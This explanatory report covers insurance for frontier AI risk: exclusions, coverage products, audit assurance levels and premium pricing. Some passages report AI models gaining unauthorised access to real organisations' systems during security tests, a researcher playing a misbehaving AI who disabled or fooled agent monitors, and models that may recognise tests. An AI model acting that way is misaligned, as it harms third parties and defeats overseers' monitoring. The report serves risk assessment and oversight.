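# Insurance for Frontier AI Risk: Pricing Cover for AI Developers and the Businesses That Build on Their Models

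## Who buys AI cover and what policies now say

Insurance for frontier AI risk covers losses that result when general-purpose AI models give wrong answers, take harmful actions or help someone do damage. It has two groups of buyers. Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train such models at or near the best current performance. Downstream businesses build products on these models or use those products in their work. The second group is large. IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* reports that 74 percent of small and midsize businesses in a survey by the specialty insurer HSB already used AI.

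Insurers find it hard to underwrite AI developers and the businesses that build on their models, that is, to decide whether to insure them, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter assessing fire risk can consult decades of claims and send someone to inspect the sprinklers, but there are few past claims for AI and the products change within months. Much of the risk also depends on things only the developer knows, such as how it trained the model and how well the safeguards held up in testing.

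### From the developer to the customer

An AI product usually passes through several companies before it reaches anyone it could harm. A frontier developer sells access to a model. A software company builds the model into an application, such as a customer service agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text). An airline or a bank deploys the agent, and a customer relies on its answers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that every company in this chain needs insurance. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells such insurance.

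The standard example of who pays for a chatbot's mistake is a small case against Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could book at the normal price and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, which the airline had to take reasonable care to keep accurate. The loss was CAD 812, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a market survey by the Washington think tank CSIS.

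Air Canada had to pay because it had deployed the chatbot and the customer had dealt with nobody else. The ruling leaves the liability of frontier developers untested, since the exchange took place before the release of ChatGPT. But when a business does build on a frontier model, its contract with the developer also tends to leave the loss with the business. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms. Under such a cap, a company that pays $60,000 a year for access to a model and loses a $2 million discrimination suit over the model's output could recover at most $60,000 from the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google do undertake to bear the cost when someone sues a customer for infringing intellectual property, but the cap still applies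 to claims of injury, defamation, discrimination or fraud. Even large companies accept these terms, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to buy from.

The downstream business is left with upstream risk, the risk from a model it relies on but does not control. It can train its staff and limit what the agent may do, but it cannot retrain the model.

### What a policy pays for

A policyholder pays a premium, and the insurer agrees to pay for certain losses up to a total limit. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had given the same wrong answer to 10,000 passengers, at a cost of CAD 812 each, or CAD 8.12 million in total. With a limit of CAD 5 million, the insurer would pay CAD 5 million and the airline would pay the remaining CAD 3.12 million. If the policy excluded AI-generated statements, the airline would pay everything.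 Insurers pass on part of their risk by buying reinsurance, so the risks that reinsurers will accept affect what cover insurers can offer.

The passengers' claims in this example are liability losses, because the airline has to compensate other people for harm they suffered. The airline would also have its own costs, such as finding the fault, taking the chatbot offline and telling passengers about the error. Insurers call these first-party losses, and many policies cover only one of the two types.

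In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy that combines first-party and liability cover, for sale from January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says an "AI Incident" triggers the cover, for instance when an AI tool exceeds its authority, exposes data or produces unsafe output. The first-party cover may pay to investigate the incident, correct the output, replace money that an agent paid out wrongly, and settle usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop. The liability cover may pay for legal defence and for damages over discrimination, infringement, injury or property damage. The same event, such as an agent sending thousands of wrong invoices, can lead to both kinds of payment.

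### Which AI losses are insurable

Some losses are unsuitable for private insurance at any price. In 1982, the actuary Baruch Berliner set out criteria for judging which losses are insurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses these to six and scores eight representative AI perils against each. The right-hand column below shows how many perils fully meet each criterion.

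| Criterion | What it requires | AI perils that fully meet it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The loss happens by chance | 4 |
| Assessability | An insurer can estimate how often losses occur and how large they are | 2 |
| Independence | One policyholder's loss does not come with everyone else's | 6 |
| Bounded maximum loss | The worst case has a ceiling | 5 |
| Economic feasibility | Some premium is acceptable to both sides | 2 |
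| No intentional act or moral hazard | The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose, or take less care because someone else will pay | 4 |

AI risks most often strain the tests of assessability and economic feasibility. Only two perils pass all six tests: hallucination, where a model confidently states something false, and model drift, where performance declines because the world no longer matches the training data. Algorithmic bias comes close. Employees' unapproved use of AI and "AI-washing", a company's false claims about its own AI, both fail on intent. Dependence on a few model providers scores worst, failing on independence, maximum loss and feasibility.

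The pass marks for hallucination on pricing and independence are open to some doubt. Leung and colleagues call pricing feasible partly because several insurers already quote a price, yet they also report that none of the AI products they studied has a published claims history. An insurer can quote a price without being able to estimate the risk. The pass on independence holds only when each deployment is considered separately, because two companies running the same model may see it hallucinate for the same reason on the same day.

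In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, reached a harsher verdict using a nine-criterion version of Berliner's test. Generative AI failed three criteria, struggled on five and passed one. CSIS, which relays the result, consistently lists maximum possible loss and information asymmetry as failures, but gives the third as loss frequency in one passage and average loss in another. The six-criterion list has no separate entry for information asymmetry, the gap between what the applicant knows and what the insurer can find out, and this omission may explain some of the difference in tone. Information asymmetry matters a good deal here because it makes moral hazard hard to police and invites adverse selection, in which the worse risks buy cover and the better ones leave because the insurer cannot tell them apart.

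Leung and colleagues then asked what insurers say they cover. They listed 55 classes of AI threat, most of them from published security catalogues, and compared each with 26 insurance items: 14 products or add-ons that name AI, six older kinds of policy, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs from public documents and settled disagreements in discussion. They coded a pair as affirmative if the product expressly covers the threat, as excluded if the wording expressly removes it, and as silent if the policy does neither and a claim would depend on disputed wording. They coded all other pairs as "no public position".

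As of May 2026, 969 of the pairs (67.8 percent) had no public position. Of the other 461, 243 were affirmative, 127 silent and 91 excluded, so insurers claimed to offer cover in 52.7 percent of the cases where they took a visible position. Intellectual property infringement and attempts to fool a classifier had the most affirmative products, with nine each. Hallucination had eight, and unapproved employee use had none.

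Leung and colleagues treat the 52.7 percent figure as an upper bound. A product page with the word "hallucination" on it was enough for an affirmative code, whatever the contract might say. More than half of the 26 columns are also products designed specifically to cover AI. The researchers coded the most widely available US exclusion as removing only three threats, but noted that a literal reading could remove far more. The Geneva Association's grid, adapted from work by the broker Aon, shows nearly the opposite. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against the eight main lines of corporate insurance, and CSIS counts 13 of its 112 cells as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. Both grids can be right, because specialist products are advertised as covering a lot, while the ordinary policies that most companies hold offer little explicit cover.

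Claimed cover also doesn't follow observed harm very closely. A companion paper that Leung and colleagues cite matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril, had only three affirmative codes. Drift may well go unreported, since a model that slowly gets worse doesn't make the news, but the mismatch suggests that insurers have so far written cover for what they can define in a contract.

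### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Most companies that use AI have never bought an AI-specific policy. Any protection they have is silent coverage, which means that a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI and the insurer never charged for that cover. Trout and colleagues believe that silent coverage in cyber, professional and general liability policies accounts for the great majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents, meaning the amount of insured activity that can produce losses.

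Insurers faced a similar problem with cyber risk. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026), they discovered some twenty years ago that ordinary policies were paying for hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced, and they responded with exclusions and a separate market for cyber insurance. But Lloyd's, the London insurance market, did not press its members to state in their property policies whether cyber losses were covered until after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017.

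A policy that doesn't mention AI gives the policyholder only weak protection. CSIS writes that today's blanket policies are generally agreed to cover AI, which seems too confident given its own examples. Coverage under some cyber policies depends on the word "user", and if that means an employee or a contractor, the actions of a rogue agent may not be covered. Leung and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an AI system, counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer. Insurers don't settle such questions in public. In September 2026 AXA XL published a report with four AI losses (a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider) and wrote that each would engage different policies. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four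 Policies* that the report did not say which policies those were.

Most US insurers base their general liability policies, the basic cover against claims for injury and damage, on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO's three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect. Jergler (2026) reports Verisk's description of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to cover for products and completed work, where it excludes injury and damage.

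All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to Lyons, the form defines this as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. The definition is broad, and the causal link can be slight. According to research by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a building contractor who uses AI for a single cost estimate and does the rest of the job by hand might lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it.

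Some insurers have gone further with their own wording. W. R. Berkley's exclusion, which became public in November 2025, bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. By April 2026, five large insurers (AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and Berkley itself) had filed to use ISO's exclusions or similar ones of their own, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That month, the news site The Information found that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

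It is much less clear how many policies now carry an exclusion. Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. These filings give insurers permission to use an exclusion, but don't show whether they have added it to any policies. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that a September 2026 study by the research institute RAND, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, found that most insurers had declared no position on AI losses. That finding is less certain than RAND's identification of insurers with exclusions, because RAND identified those from their filings and inferred the rest by elimination. Even so, silent coverage is probably still the norm at the end of 2026, though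 a growing number of insurers have the right to end it at the next renewal.

### The products on sale

Affirmative coverage expressly includes AI losses, and insurers charge for it. Much of it comes from managing general agents, firms that design and price policies while an established insurer provides the capital.

| Product | Capital behind it | What it covers | Highest limit | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
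| AIUC | Beazley | Failures of AI agents, including hallucination, infringement and data leaks | $50 million per insured | July 2025 |
| Armilla | Chaucer and Axis Capital, at Lloyd's | Underperformance, hallucination and regulatory violations | $25 million per insured since January 2026 | April 2025 |
| Munich Re aiSure | Munich Re | An AI system's shortfall against an agreed level of performance | Set for each guarantee | 2018 |
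| Testudo | Lloyd's insurers | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | No figure given | January 2026 |
| Cowbell Prime One | Cowbell | AI incidents, within a cyber policy | $10 million | April 2026 |

These products work in different ways. Under aiSure, Munich Re and the client agree on a measure such as an error rate, the client guarantees that figure to its own customers, and Munich Re pays when the system falls short. AIUC ties its insurance to certification under its own standard, AIUC-1. Testudo bases its underwriting on data about AI lawsuits. Prime One, which Cowbell (2026) offers to organisations with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion, adds AI cover to an ordinary cyber policy.

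Insurers continued to add AI cover in autumn 2026, mostly in small steps. In September the British insurer CFC followed Beazley by adding AI cover to its intellectual property policy, having already added it to seven other product lines in June (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In October the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*). Cowbell launched its standalone policy in November.

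Buyers say they want AI cover, but they have yet to spend much on it. In the Geneva Association's 2025 survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, more than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a practitioner's overview of the field, calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

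Policy limits are also low compared with the possible losses. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is thirty times the limit of AIUC's largest policy. Frontier developers buy their cover separately, but it also falls short. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025. A year later, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to pay, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

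For downstream businesses, policy terms are as much of a problem as coverage limits. AXA XL's generative AI add-on, launched in October 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that merely use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS's explanation is that only a company that controls its model can show an underwriter where the data came from and how the model was tested. Trout and colleagues want the market to grow but advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. Many technology insurers do no AI-specific assessment. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that they set the premium from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, much as they would for a payroll tool.

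### Two markets that audits might open

Insurers of AI developers and of the businesses that build on their models lack trustworthy information about what happens inside frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against relevant standards. They count insurers among those who need a reliable way to verify that promised safeguards exist. They also want governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests for exclusions, and to use public procurement to require frontier developers to hold explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which would gain from a larger market.

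If such audits worked, they could open two markets. The first is cover for developers. An underwriter who knew how a developer protects its models from theft, tests them before release and responds to incidents could offer a higher limit than today's, at a premium based on that developer's conduct. The second is cover for businesses that build on the models. Their insurers can already ask applicants about their staff and controls. They would also learn something about the underlying model from audit findings, and might then be able to price upstream risk that they now exclude or unknowingly cover.

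The two markets would need different things from an audit. A frontier developer can show its insurer the report under a nondisclosure agreement. The insurers of thousands of downstream businesses would need findings that the developer is willing to release, that apply to the version of the model their clients run, and that bear on those clients' losses. For example, a finding about how well the model is protected against theft could change the developer's premium substantially, but it would barely help an airline's insurer estimate losses from wrong answers about refunds.

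## What an audit of a frontier developer can tell an underwriter

An underwriter reading an audit of a frontier developer needs to know what the auditors examined, how closely they looked and what they took on trust. Developers, auditors and insurers have no common rules for this yet. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest proposal, which sets out the risks an audit should cover, the parts of the company it should examine, and how to grade the confidence it gives.

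### Which risks, and how much of the company

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four categories. Intentional misuse means someone uses a model to do harm, such as by mounting a cyberattack. Unintended behaviour means errors by the model itself, such as false medical information or faulty code. Air Canada's chatbot would belong here. Information security covers theft of a model or of users' data, and tampering with either. Emergent social phenomena include addiction to AI and help with self-harm. To check the list, the researchers went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. All the entries fitted the categories except incidents that involved no frontier system, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents that did no very significant harm.

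An insurer would probably draw up a different list. None of the four categories plainly covers copyright infringement, the subject of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so an underwriter might learn nothing new about that kind of claim from an audit of all four.

The proposal also asks auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate audit of one part can still give a false picture of the company's risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. A developer runs many models at once, including internal research versions and custom versions for particular customers, so a good result for the best-known model may not hold for the others. The same model can behave differently after someone changes its instructions, filters or tools. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined, for example, when a model that refuses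 harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. And a company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) exposed, in which case a thief could run the model without the safeguards that the auditors tested.

To avoid these errors, auditors would need evidence about the models and their surrounding software, the computing hardware and its uses, and governance, meaning who approves releases and how the company handles incidents. That breadth suits the developer's own insurer, but the whole report could become useless to an airline's insurer if the airline changed its settings after the audit.

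### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence an audit gives in its findings, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
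| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some inner workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, past incidents, and staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and their training data, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
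| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks, and well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws |

For insurers, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 currently matters most. In a typical AAL-1 audit, the auditor would report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit should catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it could miss abilities that take skill to draw out, or differences between what the company writes down and what it does. An insurance application also consists of the applicant's own statements, so an AAL-1 audit gives the underwriter some test results but little check on the rest of the form.

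At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, read its records of release decisions and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. They could catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a secret training run or a long-running effort to conceal something.

AAL-1 and parts of AAL-2 are feasible now. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that early AAL-1 pilots had taken place, and they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their intellectual property during audits. Much of the evidence since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents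 working inside those companies. METR's June progress report (2026) describes how one of the nonprofit's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Each project went deeper than AAL-1 on one subject, but none covered all four risk categories.

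AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. For a developer seeking $300 million of cover, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a third of one percent of the limit. No insurer would spend that much on one small downstream policy, so an audit is worth its cost for downstream businesses only if many insurers can use it.

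### Opinions and quantities

An audit produces an opinion, such as that a claim is true or a practice meets a standard. An underwriter needs to estimate how often insured losses will happen, how much each will cost, and how likely they are to strike many policyholders together. A finding that the company followed its release procedure is useful, but it doesn't provide any of these quantities. The table shows which quantities some plausible audit findings would help to estimate.

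| What an auditor might establish | How often | How costly | How correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's failure tests give the same results when the auditor reruns them | Yes, for that task and those settings | No | No |
| The developer's log of past incidents is complete | Yes, if the auditor also knows how much people used the system | Partly | Yes, if the log gives causes |
| A thief could copy the model's weights | Slightly | Yes, for the developer | Yes, since one stolen copy could harm many victims |
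| Several products run the same model version | No | No | Yes |
| Managers followed the release procedure | Direction only | No | No |
| Reporting lines match the organisation chart | No | No | No |

Audits could help underwriters most in estimating how often losses will occur. Trout and colleagues want insurers to make up for missing claims data with scores from performance evaluations, which test how often a system fails under the conditions it will meet in use. But a finding about a control doesn't by itself give a frequency. The METR researcher inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An underwriter learns from this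 that the monitoring has gaps, but would also need to know how often a model tries to exploit them to estimate losses.

The cost of a model's wrong answer depends mainly on facts that the developer's auditor never sees. The same answer might cost an airline CAD 812 and a hospital several million dollars, and the amount varies with the number of customers and the local courts.

An insurer can learn more about how losses are correlated from the causes of incidents than from their number. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, so an insurer covering all the victims would have had several claims from one mistake.

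Findings about governance, such as who reports to whom, help an underwriter decide how far to trust the rest of the report, and perhaps whether to insure the company at all. They do not bear directly on any of the three quantities.

### What a comparable record would contain

A failure rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured, and two sets of figures on Anthropic's models show how badly a comparison can mislead without them. The first comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In some runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The second set comes from Anthropic's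 first search of its own test transcripts, which found three of the four break-ins. The table lists both sets under the eight entries that a standardised record would need.

| Entry | AISI's test | Anthropic's first search |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude models |
| Definition of failure | An unsanctioned action that affects real people or organisations | Unauthorised access to a real third party's systems |
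| Number of trials, and failures | 43 runs, nine with failures | About 141,000 transcripts, three incidents |
| Testing effort | A set security exercise, run repeatedly | An automated search, which missed some relevant transcripts |
| Access given | AISI could run the model itself | Anthropic had its own transcripts |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off, internet on deliberately | Cyber safeguards off, internet on by mistake |
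| Date of report | August 4, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| Changes that would end its validity | A new model version, safeguards on, or no internet access | A new model version, or corrected network settings |

AISI's failure rate is 21 percent. Anthropic's is about one in 47,000, nearly 10,000 times lower. Both figures are correct, but the ratio between them is meaningless because one counts runs and the other counts incidents, and they use different tasks and definitions of failure. Neither helps much in estimating the failure rate of an airline's customer service agent, which would run with safeguards on and with no instruction to attack a network.

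The choice of denominator can distort a failure rate as much as the definition of failure can. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, which makes the models look about 2,500 times safer than the first search did, even though the number of known failures had risen. For insurance, the denominator should resemble the policyholder's exposure, such as the number of conversations its agent handles.

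The number of trials determines how precise a rate is. With nine failures in 43 runs, the true rate under AISI's conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Testing effort matters most when a test finds nothing, because an afternoon of casual prompting and three months of skilled red teaming can lead to the same sentence in a report. In a quick evaluation in June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, mainly through the ordinary developer interface. METR stated that these tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. Without that statement, a reader might have mistaken the model's best score for that limit.

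A developer can be wrong about which of its own safeguards are running. According to a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. The gap led the company to raise its estimate of one of its chemical and biological risks. An auditor therefore has to check that a safeguard was working during the test and is working in the product customers use.

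The last two entries determine when the record expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every certificate to name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on. A material change would then suspend the certificate until auditors had reviewed the system again. Nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as material. A fixed term would be simpler, but it fits an annual policy poorly because agents are improving quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an agent could be handling tasks eight times as long by the end of the policy year.

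Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise an auditor, or a developer commenting on a draft, could narrow the definition of failure until the failure rate looked acceptable.

### What existing standards measure

Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to consider which standards an applicant has been audited against and passed, and suggest that reinsurers might make some standards a minimum requirement for cover. How useful a certificate is depends on whether the standard prescribes specific safeguards, how quickly it changes, and whether it requires anyone to measure performance.

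| Standard | How prescriptive it is | How it keeps up | Does it require measured performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requires a management process; the company selects controls to suit its risks | Certificates last three years, with yearly checks; ISO reviews its standards about every five years | It requires monitoring, but the company chooses the measures |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary guidance, with no certificate | A supplement on generative AI in 2024; a formal review due by 2028 | It recommends measurement but sets no test |
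| STAR for AI (2025) | A detailed catalogue of security and governance controls | New versions of the catalogue | It asks for evidence of controls, not a failure rate |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | Specific requirements for AI agents | Quarterly updates | Yes, through third-party tests at least every three months |

Suppose a bank wants to show its insurer how often its customer service agent hallucinates. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, would show that the bank has a process for finding and treating AI risks, and perhaps that it listed hallucination among them. The framework from NIST, the US standards agency, goes a little further. Its 2024 supplement covers hallucination, under the term "confabulation", and suggests ways to test for it and reduce it, but the bank can choose how much of this to follow. STAR for AI, a programme of the Cloud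 Security Alliance, would give the insurer a longer list of controls to check. Two banks could satisfy any of these three even if one bank's agent hallucinated ten times as often as the other's.

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that would routinely give the insurer a test result. It requires safeguards against hallucinated output and has outside experts test for hallucinations every quarter. The result is useful for pricing if it comes with the entries in the standardised record. But AIUC-1 applies to the agent and the business behind it, and sets no controls for the upstream model provider. If the developer replaces the underlying model the day after a test, the bank's agent could run on an untested model for up to three months while the bank still holds a valid certificate.

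Insurers have built their own testing system before. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Columbian Exposition. Electric light was new, and fire insurers had little idea which equipment was safe. With money from insurers, Merrill opened a small testing laboratory there in 1894, which later became Underwriters Laboratories. Its engineers tried to make products fail and wrote standards from what they learned. In time, the laboratory sent inspectors to factories and put a label on products that passed, which underwriters could look for without understanding electrical engineering.

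Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories as proof that insurers can coordinate, and they want similarly prescriptive standards for AI agents. The parallel is good in that the laboratory started testing before insurers had long loss records for electricity. It is weaker for products that change after testing. A lamp of an approved design behaved much like the one tested, and factory inspections could confirm the match, but a frontier developer can change a model overnight for every customer. To be as informative, an AI label would need the continuous checks of AAL-2 or higher, and those checks would have to cover the developer as well as the business that holds the certificate.

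### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what an underwriter can learn from an outside review today. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report covering its models up to July 15. One section assessed misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that models cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in its previous report.

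Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

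The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had less technical access than even an AAL-1 audit calls for. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

An underwriter considering cover for Anthropic could still learn a lot from the audit. A group outside the company agrees that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low for particular models on a particular date. The group's reason for agreeing is more useful than the rating, because it suggests that an underwriter should give Anthropic little credit for its safeguards and expect the risk to rise as the models improve. The criticism of the methods is a reason to keep a wide margin for error, and the comment on monitoring is a reason not to rely on the public version alone.

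An underwriter reading Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would find likelihoods stated in words, not numbers. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed, and "somewhat likely" that its defences would mitigate the catastrophic harm if they did. One underwriter might read these as 1 percent and 70 percent, which implies a 0.3 percent chance that such misalignment exists and the defences fail. Another might read them as 5 percent and 60 percent, which implies a 2 percent chance, almost seven times as high. Both readings are reasonable. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case their behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

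The review also does not estimate what a catastrophe would cost or how many policyholders it would affect. It leaves out ordinary losses, such as those from bad refund advice.

Deeper access answered more questions, but it didn't produce a loss estimate either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to assess another part of the same document, on the risk from AI that automates research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An insurer could use that finding, for example by requiring policyholders to report when their models cross a threshold. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the company's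 February report did not adequately support its risk rating of "very low".

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was giving a personal view, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra concludes that, for now, outside investigators should spend their time producing evidence instead of checking claims. This seems right for catastrophic risks, and it means that a developer can't give an insurer a loss probability, because the developer doesn't have one either. The objection is weaker for everyday failures. An auditor can count how often a model misstates a refund policy, provided someone has defined a misstatement and run enough trials.

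For now, an insurer could use such reviews to set a policy's terms more confidently than its price. METR's agreement with the "low" rating applied to the models of July 15 and depended on their limited capabilities. A policy that relied on METR's agreement could require the developer to report each more capable model and let the insurer reconsider the terms. That clause might apply quite often, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

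## How test results become a premium

Suppose a bank's insurer knows, from careful testing, how often the bank's customer service agent fails. It still has to turn that failure rate into a price. Trout and colleagues give a formula for this, which they call schematic:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The insurer multiplies severity, probability and exposure to get the expected loss, which is the average it would pay over many years like this one, and uses the other terms to adjust that figure.

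### A worked premium

The table fills in the formula with invented figures for the bank.

| Term | What it measures | Where the figure comes from | Value for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How much the bank uses the agent | Usage records | 2,000,000 conversations a year |
| Probability | The chance that a conversation leads to a claim | Performance evaluations, then claims data | 1 in 10,000 fails seriously; 1 failure in 100 becomes a claim |
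| Severity | The average cost of a claim | Past claims, including claims over human errors; red teaming for the worst cases | $40,000 |
| System specification | Features such as autonomy and safeguards | Audits and questionnaires | 0.8 |
| Sector | How costly mistakes are in this line of business | Claims in the same industry | 1.25 |
| Accumulation loading | The chance that one cause brings claims from many policyholders at once | Catastrophe scenarios | 1.3 |
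| Profit margin | The share of the premium the insurer wants to keep | The insurer's own target | 10 percent |

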